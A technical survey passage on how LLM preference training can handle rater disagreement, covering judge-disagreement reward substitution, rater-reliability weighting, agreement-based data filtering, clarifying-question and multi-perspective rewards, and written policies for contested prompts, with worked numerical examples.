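$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

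Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, use this to cancel the influence of disputed answers. Several AI judges rate each answer from 1 to $L$, and disagreement is the gap between the highest and lowest rating as a share of the largest possible gap:

$$d_i = \frac{\max_j r_{ij} - \min_j r_{ij}}{L-1}$$

If $d_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the answer's reward becomes the average reward of the unflagged answers in its group:

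$$r_i' = \begin{cases}\bar r_{\text{unflagged}} & \text{if } d_i > \tau\\ r_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The next table works through four invented answers with two judges, a five-point scale and a threshold of 0.30.

| Answer | Ratings | $d$ | Average | Advantage before | New reward | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 2 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 1.17 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.65 | 3 | 1.41 |
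| C | 2 and 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.39 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.43 | 1 | −1.41 |

Before the substitution, training pushes hardest towards A, which one judge rated poor. Afterwards, A has no effect on the update and training pushes hardest towards B. The new mean and standard deviation also change the other answers' advantages. B's more than doubles, and C's becomes zero because its reward now equals the average. Giving A a reward of zero would not work, because zero is below the average and training would make A less likely. If the judges split on all four answers, there are no unflagged rewards to average, and the prompt drops out of the update. A KL penalty, which Liu and colleagues left out, would still act on flagged answers.

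A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with this method, using judges that scored each answer against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. The best model trained with a single judge scored 0.339 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers.

| Source of the reward | Without substitution | With substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | 0.347 |
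| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | 0.364 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, plain average | not reported | 0.295 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone, with DeepSeek used only for flagging | 0.339 | 0.342 |

The substitution helped a lot in two cases and barely in another, and the plain average of DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini scored below either judge alone. The threshold results are also erratic. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, flagging 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but flagging 2% lowered it to 0.273. It is hard to see why ignoring so few answers would lower the score so much, and the reported intervals cover the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the team repeated the training five times, and the advantage over the best single judge (0.412 against 0.406) was not statistically significant.

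The judges also disagreed almost entirely in one direction, because GPT-4o-mini was more lenient. In four further runs that paired it with a newer DeepSeek model, the method flagged 25% of answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of them. For example, one rubric required answers to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother should not be overridden. GPT-4o-mini gave 4.99 to an answer arguing that overriding her refusal could be justified, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96, so the method discarded a low rating that the answer deserved under the rubric. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter could remove cases in which a single judge correctly identifies a safety problem. Subtracting each judge's usual rating before comparing the scores would at least stop a constant difference in strictness from counting as disagreement.

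### Estimating which raters to trust

Where several people have voted, a developer can estimate how reliable each person is and trust their labels accordingly. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that every pair has one true preference and that a rater reports it with probability $\eta$, the rater's reliability. If the policy model currently gives the rater's choice a probability $p$ of being the true preference, the probability that the label is correct is

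$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Training uses $w$ as a soft label and moves each rater's reliability estimate towards the average $w$ of their labels. It repeats both steps on each new batch.

For a rater with a reliability of 0.9, the weight $w$ is 0.9 if the model is undecided about a pair, and 0.16 if the model gives the rater's choice only a 2% chance. The size of the update is proportional to $w-p$, compared with $1-p$ in ordinary DPO, so in the second case this factor shrinks from 0.98 to 0.14. As long as reliability is above 0.5, $w$ is larger than $p$, and even a low-weight update moves the model slightly towards the rater's choice. Cao and colleagues describe a weight near zero as flipping training towards the opposite preference, but under the formula this happens only when the rater's reliability has fallen below 0.5.

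The RE-PO paper compares the method with ordinary DPO on MultiPref, which identifies its 227 raters, and scores the resulting models with AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. That win rate was 36.7% with DPO and 41.1% with RE-PO for Llama-3-8B, and 28.8% and 31.8% for Mistral-7B. With a DeepSeek model as the judge, the Llama win rate rose similarly, from 36.3% to 40.4%.

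The reliability estimates depend on the policy model's own preferences. Cao and colleagues report that most raters ended up with a reliability close to 1, but those whose labels were systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences ended up much lower. They prove that the estimates converge on the truth if the model already matches the true preferences. They also added errors to copies of a dataset, treating GPT-4o's labels as the truth, and found that the estimates tracked the error rate closely. This is good evidence that the method can detect artificial noise, but not that the raters it marked down on MultiPref were making mistakes.

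Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, compare raters with each other instead. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), estimates how often each rater votes for A, for B or for a tie when the true preference is each of these. It then infers the true preference for every pair, drops the pairs it infers to be ties, and weights the rest by agreement. If $P$ is the share of non-tie votes for A, counting reliable raters more heavily, the weight is

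$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\left(\frac{1-H(P)}{\lambda}\right)+1\right)$$

The entropy $H(P)$ is 0 when the votes are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight depends on agreement. With $\lambda = 1$ and equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 split 0.59 and a 2–2 split 0.50. An evenly split pair therefore gets more than half the weight of a unanimous one, provided it was not dropped at an earlier step.

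Simple vote aggregation labelled 12% of MultiPref pairs as ties, and RGPO raised this to 29%. Huang and colleagues take the increase as a sign that RGPO recognises ambiguous pairs. But a pair that split raters over a religious joke can then leave the training data as a tie, just like two paraphrases that nobody could tell apart.

Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate rose from 35.6% with DPO to 38.3% with RGPO. Removing the agreement weights from RGPO lowered it to 37.5%, and using only the weights gave 35.8%, so most of the gain came from the inferred labels and the dropped ties. Results with other models and training methods ranged from large gains to small losses on some benchmarks.

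Huang and colleagues also found gains on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters. They treated the first vote listed for each pair as coming from one rater, the second as coming from another, and so on. They argue that scores differ systematically between these positions. Still, if the method works with made-up raters, its benefit may not come from identifying unreliable people. Dropping a similar number of pairs at random would have been a useful comparison.

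### Keeping only the agreed cases

Selecting data by agreement is a more drastic version of the same idea. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) had Mistral-7B write 54,236 answers. One AI model, given three different rubrics, scored each answer for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. The researchers kept an answer for training only if its three scores were close together and either all high or all low. That left 1,871 answers, or 3.45%.

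The model trained on these answers scored 7.50 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.41 before training and 7.10 after training on the same number of random answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method slightly lowered the score. Agreement here means that an answer was good or bad in every respect, not that people agreed about it. The role of the closeness rule is also unclear. Yao and colleagues report that removing it more than doubled the number of accepted answers, but it should have excluded very little, because the variance limit was 2.5 and three scores between 7 and 10 can have a variance of at most 2, or 3 by the formula for samples.

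*RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026), a study of sexism detection, provides a better test because it used human votes and several random controls. Six people had each labelled the study's social media posts as sexist or not. The study treated the majority's label as the chosen answer and the opposite label as the rejected one, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on different subsets, ranked mainly by rater agreement. F1 measures how well the model's labels match the majority's, and 1 is a perfect match.

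| Training data | Pairs | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.724 |
| Only posts with a 3–3 split | 665 | 0.653 |
| Unanimous posts | 1,661 | 0.821 |
| Half with the highest agreement | 2,768 | 0.819 |
| Random half | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| Everything | 5,536 | 0.821 |
| Everything, with high-agreement posts repeated | 5,536 | 0.826 |

Training only on evenly split posts did harm, but mixing them with the other posts did no visible harm. The first result isn't surprising, since evenly split posts have no majority and some tie-break must have supplied their labels. In five comparisons across two datasets and three models, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between agreement-ranked subsets and random subsets of equal size. With only 554 pairs, a small Llama model did worse when trained on unanimous posts than on random ones (0.512 against 0.543). This disadvantage disappeared when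 the researchers kept the original mix of agreement levels and ranked posts within each level.

In the earlier illustration, a weak flag marked 119 pairs, and 85 of them were false alarms. If a random half of the data trains a model about as well as all of it, dropping those 85 does little harm, but there may also be little to gain from dropping the other 34. Labelling short posts is much simpler than writing long answers, so the half-data result may not carry over.

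RA-DPO also includes one of the few tests of predicted agreement, though not for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model to predict rater agreement from a post's text, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.351 with actual agreement. They combined the prediction with the classifier's confidence and a measure of uncertainty about individual words, and had the classifier abstain on the half of the posts with the lowest combined score. Accuracy on the rest was 88.7%, compared with 82.8% on all posts and 87.9% when confidence alone decided. Using the test posts' actual votes raised accuracy to 96.2%. Part of that increase comes from abstaining on posts that split raters 3–3, where no classifier can reliably match the majority label. A classifier trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached 95.1% using only its own confidence, so good abstention didn't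 require predicted agreement.

### Whether dissent is error

RE-PO and RGPO assume that each pair has a true preference, so a rater who keeps voting against it must be unreliable. Huang and colleagues write that the inferred preference is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer", but their method still reduces the influence of raters who often depart from it. On the pluralist view, many of those raters are correctly reporting which response is better for them. For example, a low-income student who wants to hear about the Pell Grant isn't making a mistake, even if most other users would rather not hear about it.

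A single reliability number can't distinguish a careless rater from a careful one who disagrees with the majority on one subject. Suppose one rater clicks at random on 40% of pairs and so contradicts the majority on 20% of them. Another rater is careful and also contradicts the majority on 20% of pairs, all of them jokes about religion. If the formula gives every majority vote a weight of 0.98 and every dissenting vote 0.1, both raters end up with a reliability of about 0.80. The careful rater's votes then count for less on every subject, including unrelated ones such as Australian geography.

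The pattern of dissent would tell them apart:

- **Repeated judgments.** The careless rater will often reverse a vote when shown the same pair again with the answers swapped, and the careful one rarely will.
- **Dissent that clusters.** Random slips are spread over all subjects. If two people each make independent slips on 20% of pairs, they will both dissent on about 4% of the pairs they share, whereas two people who object to the same jokes could both dissent on up to 20%.
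- **Questions with known answers.** A rater who gets these right but dissents on contested prompts is probably competent, so a developer could estimate reliability from the factual questions alone.
- **Predicting held-out votes.** If a model trained on half of a rater's dissenting votes predicts the other half better than a model of the average rater does, the dissent isn't random.
- **Reasons.** A rater who points to a real bug in a program has caught something that the majority missed.

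Existing datasets support few of these checks. The clustering test needs rater identities and many pairs judged by the same raters. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs and 200 judgments per person, so two raters assigned at random would share only about four pairs. A developer would have to pool raters who seem similar or collect new votes. Consistency also doesn't show that a rater is right, since someone who has misunderstood the guidelines will repeat the same mistake, and an opponent of vaccination may consistently prefer bad medical advice. These checks can rule out carelessness, but the developer must still decide whether a sincere minority should influence the answer.

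A higher score from an AI judge can't show whether dissenting votes are mistakes or sincere preferences. Suppose two datasets have identical votes, but the dissenting fifth are mistakes in one and sincere preferences in the other. RE-PO would produce the same model from both, and AlpacaEval 2 would give it the same win rate. The dissenting raters would feel differently about the new answers in the two cases, but the benchmark doesn't measure that. A second AI judge doesn't help if it also gives one verdict per comparison.

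The improvement may even come from moving the model towards conventional taste, which an AI judge could well share. The experiments with RE-PO, RGPO, group-average substitution and Yao's data selection include no new human ratings of the trained models' answers. The sexism study used human labels as its standard, but mostly the majority's, so a model could not score better by representing the minority. It would be more informative to have new raters judge the answers, and to report the results separately for raters who resemble those whose votes the method discounted.

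### What happens to a prompt left out of training

If a developer deletes every comparison about religious jokes, users will still ask for such jokes and the policy model will still answer. Its answer will depend on what it learned from the remaining comparisons and on how it behaved before fine-tuning, so the developer will have settled the contested question without examining it. The model may become more willing to joke about religion if raters liked jokes about politicians, or it may start refusing if most of the remaining pairs on sensitive subjects favour refusals.

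In the sexism data, leaving contested posts out of training did not make models more neutral about them. Models trained only on unanimous posts still labelled the contested ones, and their accuracy against the majority label on those posts was between 63% and 67%, the same range as for models trained on all posts.

Filtering also changes the mix of comparisons within a subject. On religion, the remaining comparisons will be ones where nearly everyone agreed, such as a polite refusal preferred to a hateful joke. A model trained on these could learn that refusing is the best response to any request for a religious joke, even though the original raters were evenly divided over milder ones. The subject's share of the data also shrinks. If religion makes up 5% of the pairs and the filter removes half of them but only 15% of the rest, its share falls to 3%.

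Yao and colleagues suggest that something like this may have affected mathematics. Their model's score on the MT-Bench maths questions fell from 6.45 to 5.70. They say strict filtering may have left too few maths prompts, and the conciseness rubric may have penalised long derivations. Training methods that didn't use the filter also lowered the maths score, so the filter isn't clearly the cause.

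A developer who filters should therefore compare the model's answers to the excluded prompts before and after training. Sometimes the developer can keep the prompt and drop only the disputed comparison. Raters who disagree over the length of the necklace answers might all prefer either one to an answer that recommends the wrong gift, and those comparisons can stay in the data.

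## Training the model to hedge, ask or give several perspectives

A developer can train the model to respond to a contested prompt by stating its uncertainty, asking what the user means, answering several readings of the request, or setting out the main positions on a disputed question. Leaving the contested comparison out of training doesn't settle how the model should respond. Researchers have trained small models to present several perspectives without being asked, but they applied the training to every prompt and didn't use predicted disagreement to pick the prompts that need it.

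### Matching the response to the cause

A flag shows that raters would probably disagree, but the right response depends on why they would. The untested proposal below matches responses to the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found.

| Cause of the split | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | Ask which reading the user wants, or answer both |
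| Length, format or complexity | Gold or silver necklace as a gift | An ordinary answer, kept short, with an offer of more detail |
| Aesthetic taste | Refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | One poem, revised on request |
| A mistake that some raters miss | An algorithm in number theory | A checked answer that states any remaining doubt |
| A disputed question | Whether a language model would need a body to be sentient | The main positions and the reasons for them |
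| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | Whatever a written policy prescribes |

The necklace prompt shows why the same strategy won't work for every flagged prompt. The long answer lists factors to consider, and the short one is that it depends on personal preference. Neither recommends gold or silver, so the raters weren't disagreeing about which metal is better. A survey of opinions on the two metals would look much like the long answer and would displease the raters who wanted the short one.

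Stating uncertainty is also easy to misapply. A model should admit doubt when it lacks knowledge, but it may be quite certain that people disagree about jokes on religion, in which case "I'm not sure" would be inaccurate.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines an Overton response to a disputed question as one that presents every reasonable answer instead of picking one. The paper calls an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively or nearly everyone accepts it, and reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive or a large part of the population would agree with it. The reasonable answers to a question make up its Overton window, a term political scientists use for the range of views the public finds acceptable.

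Few flagged prompts would need an Overton response, and Zhang and colleagues' list of ten causes has no separate category for disputed opinions. Unclear requests are more common, accounting for about a fifth of diverging pairs, but most flagged prompts still wouldn't need a clarifying question. In the earlier illustration, 34 of 119 flags were correct. If a fifth of those involve an unclear request, about 7 of the 119 flagged pairs need a question. A developer therefore has to sort flagged prompts by cause before training on them.

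### Demonstrations, rubrics and simulated replies

The simplest use of a sorted flag is to write new demonstrations. People or a stronger model write a suitable response to each flagged prompt, and the developer trains the policy model to imitate it. For Overton responses, Sorensen and colleagues suggest sampling several answers from a model, perhaps prompting it for variety, and training on a synthesis of them. In an early system, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), separate models, each tuned to a community, commented on the prompt, and the main model summarised their comments. This improved coverage of values by up to 50.3% without training the main model to write syntheses unaided, but it requires several models for every answer.

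A developer can also change the grading by telling raters or AI judges to score a good clarifying question as highly as a good answer on prompts that the sorter marks as unclear. This takes little effort, but it rewards the question whether or not the user's reply would help the model answer.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) avoids that problem by simulating the next exchange. Several annotators each give the answer they would expect to an ambiguous request. The simulation then produces each annotator's reply to the model's question and the model's next answer. Each annotator prefers whichever response leads to the expected answer, and the combined preferences become training labels. Ties go to the direct answer so that the model doesn't ask needlessly.

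Suppose two of four users who send the PostgreSQL prompt want an imitation of a command line, and the other two want a description of the server. A direct answer satisfies only two of them, while a question followed by the right answer satisfies all four, so the question is preferred. If all four want the command line, both responses satisfy everyone, and the direct answer is preferred.

This rule makes a question look almost free. If 19 of 20 users want the command line, it still favours asking, which delays 19 people to help one. A developer could charge a cost $c$ for the extra turn. If $p$ is the share of users who mean the most common reading, asking is worthwhile when

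$$1 - c > p$$

If the penalty for asking is 0.2, the model should ask when users are evenly split on what the PostgreSQL prompt means, but not when 90% of them want the same thing. Rater disagreement can help estimate $p$, as long as the raters disagree about the prompt's meaning and not about the length of the answers.

### A reward for covering the positions raters hold

For disputed questions, the developer can add a bonus to the ordinary reward:

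$$R(x,y) = q(x,y) + f(x)\left[\alpha\,C(x,y) - \gamma\,U(x,y)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the ordinary reward, and $f(x)$ is 1 if the prompt is flagged as a disputed question and 0 otherwise. $C$ is the share of listed positions that the answer presents, and $U$ is the share of the answer's positions that are not on the list. $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the weights.

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. The votes show only that raters split between a flat no and an answer that the question is open. In a hypothetical follow-up, the developer also asks raters for their own views and finds three positions: a body is unnecessary, a body is necessary, and nobody can yet tell. The ordinary rewards below are invented, and both weights are 1.

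| Answer | $q$ | $C$ | $U$ | Reward with flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flat no | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Calls the question open | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.23 |
| Gives all three positions with reasons | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1.70 |
| Gives the three positions and three invented ones | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.30 |

The flag changes which answer training favours, from the flat no to the three-position answer. The penalty for unsupported positions is essential, because the padded answer would otherwise score highest, at 1.80.

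A false alarm is harmful under this reward. Suppose the necklace prompt gets the same flag, with "gold", "silver" and "it depends" as the listed positions. If the long answer covers all three and the short one only the last, the bonus favours the long answer by 0.67. The developer could set $f(x)$ to the probability that the prompt is disputed. But at a probability of 0.1, the flat no would score 1.03 on the sentience prompt and the three-position answer 0.80, so the bonus would no longer change the outcome. This reward needs a much more accurate flag than current ones.

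### Training on coverage

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) tested a similar reward without a flag. Their data came from ValuePrism, which pairs social situations with 218,000 values, rights and duties that a language model wrote and people reviewed. They treated each value, right or duty as a perspective on its situation, removed near-duplicates, and had a language model add perspectives until every situation had at least five.

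Training of the policy models began with 16,000 demonstrations written by a larger model. Each response lists its perspectives in a fixed format and then summarises them for the user. Reinforcement learning with GRPO on 12,000 examples followed. A similarity model matches the listed perspectives one to one with the reference perspectives for the situation, so a single vague sentence can't count as covering several references. If four of eight references are matched, coverage is 0.5.

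The reward consists of up to 1.5 points for coverage, up to 0.3 for uniqueness (perspectives that don't repeat each other), and up to 0.2 for correct formatting.

The next table compares the trained Qwen3-8B, which was not asked for several perspectives, with models that were. The first score measures how strongly responses entail the reference perspectives in Fu and colleagues' own test set. The second comes from an adjusted version of OvertonBench, an independent benchmark, with a Gemini model as the judge.

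| Model | Own test set | OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, not asked | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, asked | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| *Modular Pluralism* | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly helped the small model on both tests. Its lead over GPT-5.4 on the first test is less impressive, because it had learned from references in the same style and from the same source as that test's. On the second test, an independent benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher.

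Accurate matching mattered a great deal. On situations with five reference perspectives, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.6 after training with the full method. When trained with an off-the-shelf similarity model and no one-to-one pairing, it scored 30.1, below the 33.2 that the untrained model scored when asked for several perspectives.

This reward does not penalise an unsupported perspective as long as it differs from the others on the list, so the policy model can add positions that nobody holds without lowering its reward. It may also have learned that every question has at least five sides, since every situation in the data does. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark on recognising viewpoints in arguments, found that language models tend to overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a discussion contains, so using a language model to write or check the list of positions could add to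 the problem.

### What counts as covering a position

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OvertonBench, which scores a model's answer by the share of viewpoints it covers. In the study, 1,208 participants in the United States each answered three of 60 questions on politics and values. They wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4.

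Participants expressed six viewpoints on a question about gun control. About 61% wanted stricter laws, and about 5% wanted some regulation while affirming the constitutional right to bear arms. An answer that covered only these two viewpoints would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, and would give the same answer a score of 0.66.

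The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42. Even if a viewpoint counted as covered when any of the eight models covered it, the score would only reach 0.69. On the weighted version, seven of the eight did worse than a hypothetical model that always represented only the largest group. Rankings also depended on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the political questions but had the lowest weighted score on the questions about values and everyday life.

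A perfect score may not be a sensible target, though, because some of the viewpoints may not reappear in a new sample. About 60 people answered each question, and the grouping found an average of 7.1 viewpoints on the values questions and 9.6 on the political ones. That averages six to nine people per viewpoint, and the group with 5% on gun control would be about three people.

Looser definitions of coverage produce much higher scores. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) counts a value as covered if an answer to a clinical case mentions it at all, and reports average coverage of 0.85 when weighted by physicians' preferences. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), which compares generated book reviews with human ones, Gemini 2.5, writing as different personas, covered 98% of the topics that people raised. Every model covered a considerably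 smaller share of the perspectives people took on those topics. A model could therefore easily earn a reward based on mentions by listing considerations without arguing for any of them.

Any score also depends on whom the researchers asked. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a benchmark can only measure coverage of the viewpoints that its data collection reveals, and recommends naming the population. A sample of Americans would probably not reveal that both 1957 and 1963 are defensible dates for Malaysia's independence.

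Asking people to rate every answer during training is impractical, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. But they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so the other seven scores in each comparison still came from people. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. The human scores are close together, which makes any ranking unstable, but the predictions also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first when people had put it seventh. A developer who used such predictions as a training reward would rely on them for every answer.

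### How AI judges can train the behaviour away

AI judges also rate general quality, both in benchmarks and to produce training labels. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge on MultiPref and found that it picked a winner about as often when raters diverged as when they agreed. A judge could do this without favouring any type of response, so the researchers also checked which types it favoured.

To study refusals, Zhang and colleagues took pairs of answers from MultiPref on which raters' preferences diverged and whose prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data. When one answer complied and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers refused, refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time and lost 12%, and those that criticised the user's request or values won 65% and lost 25%. Refusals that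 only stated that the model couldn't comply won just 22% of the time. The results don't show which way the human votes leaned, so the judge may partly have followed a majority of raters.

For unclear requests, the researchers used prompts from CocoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out as written. Responses came from Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, and the researchers kept only those that CocoNot's own evaluation accepted. The judge's scores averaged 8.48 out of 10 for answers that covered several readings and 6.94 for clarifying questions. The two sets of responses didn't necessarily come from the same prompts or models, which may explain part of the gap. Part of the gap may also be fair, since an answer to several readings gives the user something immediately. But the judge scored only a single response, so the scores don't account for the better answer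 that a question might have led to.

Using such scores as the reward would train the model to stop asking clarifying questions. Suppose the policy model writes four responses to an unclear request. Three each answer several readings of it and score 8.48, and one asks a question and scores 6.94. Under GRPO, the question gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three responses get 0.58 each. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages would be the same if the gap were only 0.1 points. Slightly but consistently lower scores for questions are therefore enough to make them rare.

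The same thing can happen with preference labels. If a developer dropped the ties and used the judge's verdicts on the refusal pairs as DPO training data, 79% of the remaining pairs would push the model towards complying. This would gradually weaken the effect of earlier demonstrations of good refusals or questions. Developers who choose between finished models by benchmark score apply similar pressure. In the WildBench audit, clarifying questions lost five of six comparisons.

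Overton responses seem to be at less risk. When GPT-5.4 rated responses for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and depth, Fu and colleagues' trained Qwen3-8B averaged 4.73, compared with 4.37 for the untrained model prompted to give several perspectives. Judges apparently like broad answers, so asking and declining are the behaviours that need protection.

Reward models trained on human votes aren't a safe substitute. The scores of the one Padmakumar and colleagues tested correlated at 0.802 with estimated human preferences on prompts with a single correct answer, but at 0.572 on prompts with several. On datasets it hadn't trained on, the figures were 0.694 and 0.251, though the first rests on only ten prompts. The scores are therefore least reliable on the prompts where the developer wants the model to hedge, ask or give several perspectives. When the model asks a question, the developer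 could simulate the user's reply and score the answer that follows, which would remove the judge's main reason for marking the question down. A separate rubric for flagged prompts could keep the judge from marking down justified refusals.

### False balance, evasion and length

The most serious objection to Overton responses is that they can give a bad position the same standing as a good one. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this risk of false balance. Their definition allows it because an answer can count as reasonable if enough people believe it, so a popular myth about vaccines could qualify unless the developer excludes it.

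Flags based on disagreement make the problem worse, because raters also disagree when some of them miss a mistake. In the number-theory example, the user wanted an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, and one answer named the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. A model trained to present both sides whenever raters disagree would present the sieve as a valid option.

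Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each position has, though they note that language models struggle to do this. A more basic safeguard would be to check first whether the question has a correct answer. The developer would then reward the model for covering several positions only on questions judged to be open, and would need people with relevant knowledge to list those positions.

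The score also depends on how the viewpoints are weighted. On the gun-control question, an answer that covered the four smallest of the remaining viewpoints and omitted both of those described above would score 0.67 with equal weights, even though about two thirds of participants held the omitted views. Weighting by popularity would lower the score to about 0.34, but then the model would lose little by ignoring a small group. Neither scheme reflects which position has the better arguments.

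A second objection is that a model that lists positions avoids the question. Someone who asks whether to accept a job offer may want a recommendation. Sorensen and colleagues reply that models often give confident but inconsistent advice, which affects users' decisions, and that seeing several views encourages people to deliberate. This is a good reason to present alternatives, but it doesn't rule out also giving a recommendation.

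Evidence on how users receive such answers is thin. On the 15 political questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with people's judgments of political slant from an earlier study. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. But with only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about a third of the time. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out minority views. They leave the effect of hedging and wordiness on perceived bias to future work.

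In the Malaysian study, Chua and colleagues meant each prompt to have one answer that agreed, one that disagreed and one that was balanced. This could have given more direct evidence of whether participants liked balance, but the models that wrote the answers didn't always take the intended position, so the acceptance rates can't show it.

Models may also give less balanced answers to users who have already taken a side, when balance is most needed. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the separate claims that people made in online discussions, and found that the answers systematically covered fewer of those claims once the user's own belief was revealed. A developer should therefore include versions of each disputed prompt in which the user states a position.

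Finally, presenting several positions takes space, and length is already the most common cause of disagreement. Training for coverage could reduce disagreement about content but create disagreement about length. When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness term, responses kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, but coverage was no better (53.9 without the term and 54.6 with it, on situations with five perspectives). With the term, length levelled off, and the trained models wrote less than untrained models asked for several perspectives. But giving uniqueness a third of the weight of coverage, instead of a fifth, cut the coverage score to 48.8.

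The uniqueness term stops repetition, but an answer with nine distinct viewpoints would still be too long for many users. A developer could subtract a small amount from the reward for each word, or reward a short answer that names the two or three most widely held positions and offers to explain the others.

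## Handing contested cases to a written policy

Some disputes have no compromise answer. When half the raters want the model to help with a request and half want it to refuse, the model has to do one or the other. A developer can decide such cases in advance in a written policy and reward answers that follow it. The components for this exist, but no published system appears to use predicted disagreement to decide when to apply a written rule during fine-tuning. Because current flags miss most disputes, they are probably more useful for showing developers where a rule is missing than for triggering rules.

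### From a flag to a rule

A complete system would work in four steps:

1. The system flags a prompt whose answers have a wide predicted spread.
2. A classifier identifies the type of dispute. Disputes over length or taste go back to ordinary training.
3. For the remaining prompts, the system looks for a rule in the written policy that covers the request.
4. A grader, which is an AI judge that has been given the rule, scores how well each answer follows it. This score replaces or outweighs the learned reward.

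If both scores run from 0 to 1, the developer can mix them:

$$R(x,y) = \left(1-w(x)\right)r(x,y) + w(x)\,g(x,y)$$

Here $r$ is the learned reward, $g$ is the grader's score and $w(x)$ is the weight of the rule. The weight is 0 if the prompt isn't flagged or no rule matches it. A weight of 1 replaces the learned reward entirely.

Raters disagreed over whether the model should comply with or refuse a MultiPref prompt about a video game in which players overthrow the US government. In this example, a hypothetical written policy tells the model to help with games and fiction about political violence, but never to give instructions that would work in real life. The scores below are invented.

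| Answer | $r$ | $g$ | Reward at $w=0$ | $w=0.3$ | $w=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designs the game | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Refuses politely | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Designs the game and adds working sabotage instructions | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

Without the rule, training favours the sabotage instructions, perhaps because raters tend to like detail. With it, training favours the harmless game design at either weight. In general, if the learned reward favours the wrong answer by $\Delta$ and the grader favours the right one by $G$, the rule prevails when

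$$w > \frac{\Delta}{\Delta+G}$$

The sabotage answer scores 0.15 higher than the game design on the learned reward and 1 lower on the rule, so any weight above 0.13 on the rule is enough to rank the game design first.

### Missed flags and false flags

If the detector misses the video game prompt, $w$ is 0 and training makes the sabotage instructions more likely. Nobody is alerted, because the prompt looks uncontested. Such misses would be common, since the detector missed 116 of 150 diverging pairs in the earlier illustration.

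Even a perfect disagreement detector would miss some rule violations, because raters can agree on an answer that breaks a rule. If all four raters liked the extra detail and overlooked the danger, they would not disagree. Rules against serious harm should therefore apply to every request they cover, regardless of predicted disagreement. A disagreement flag makes more sense as a trigger for rules meant to settle differences of opinion.

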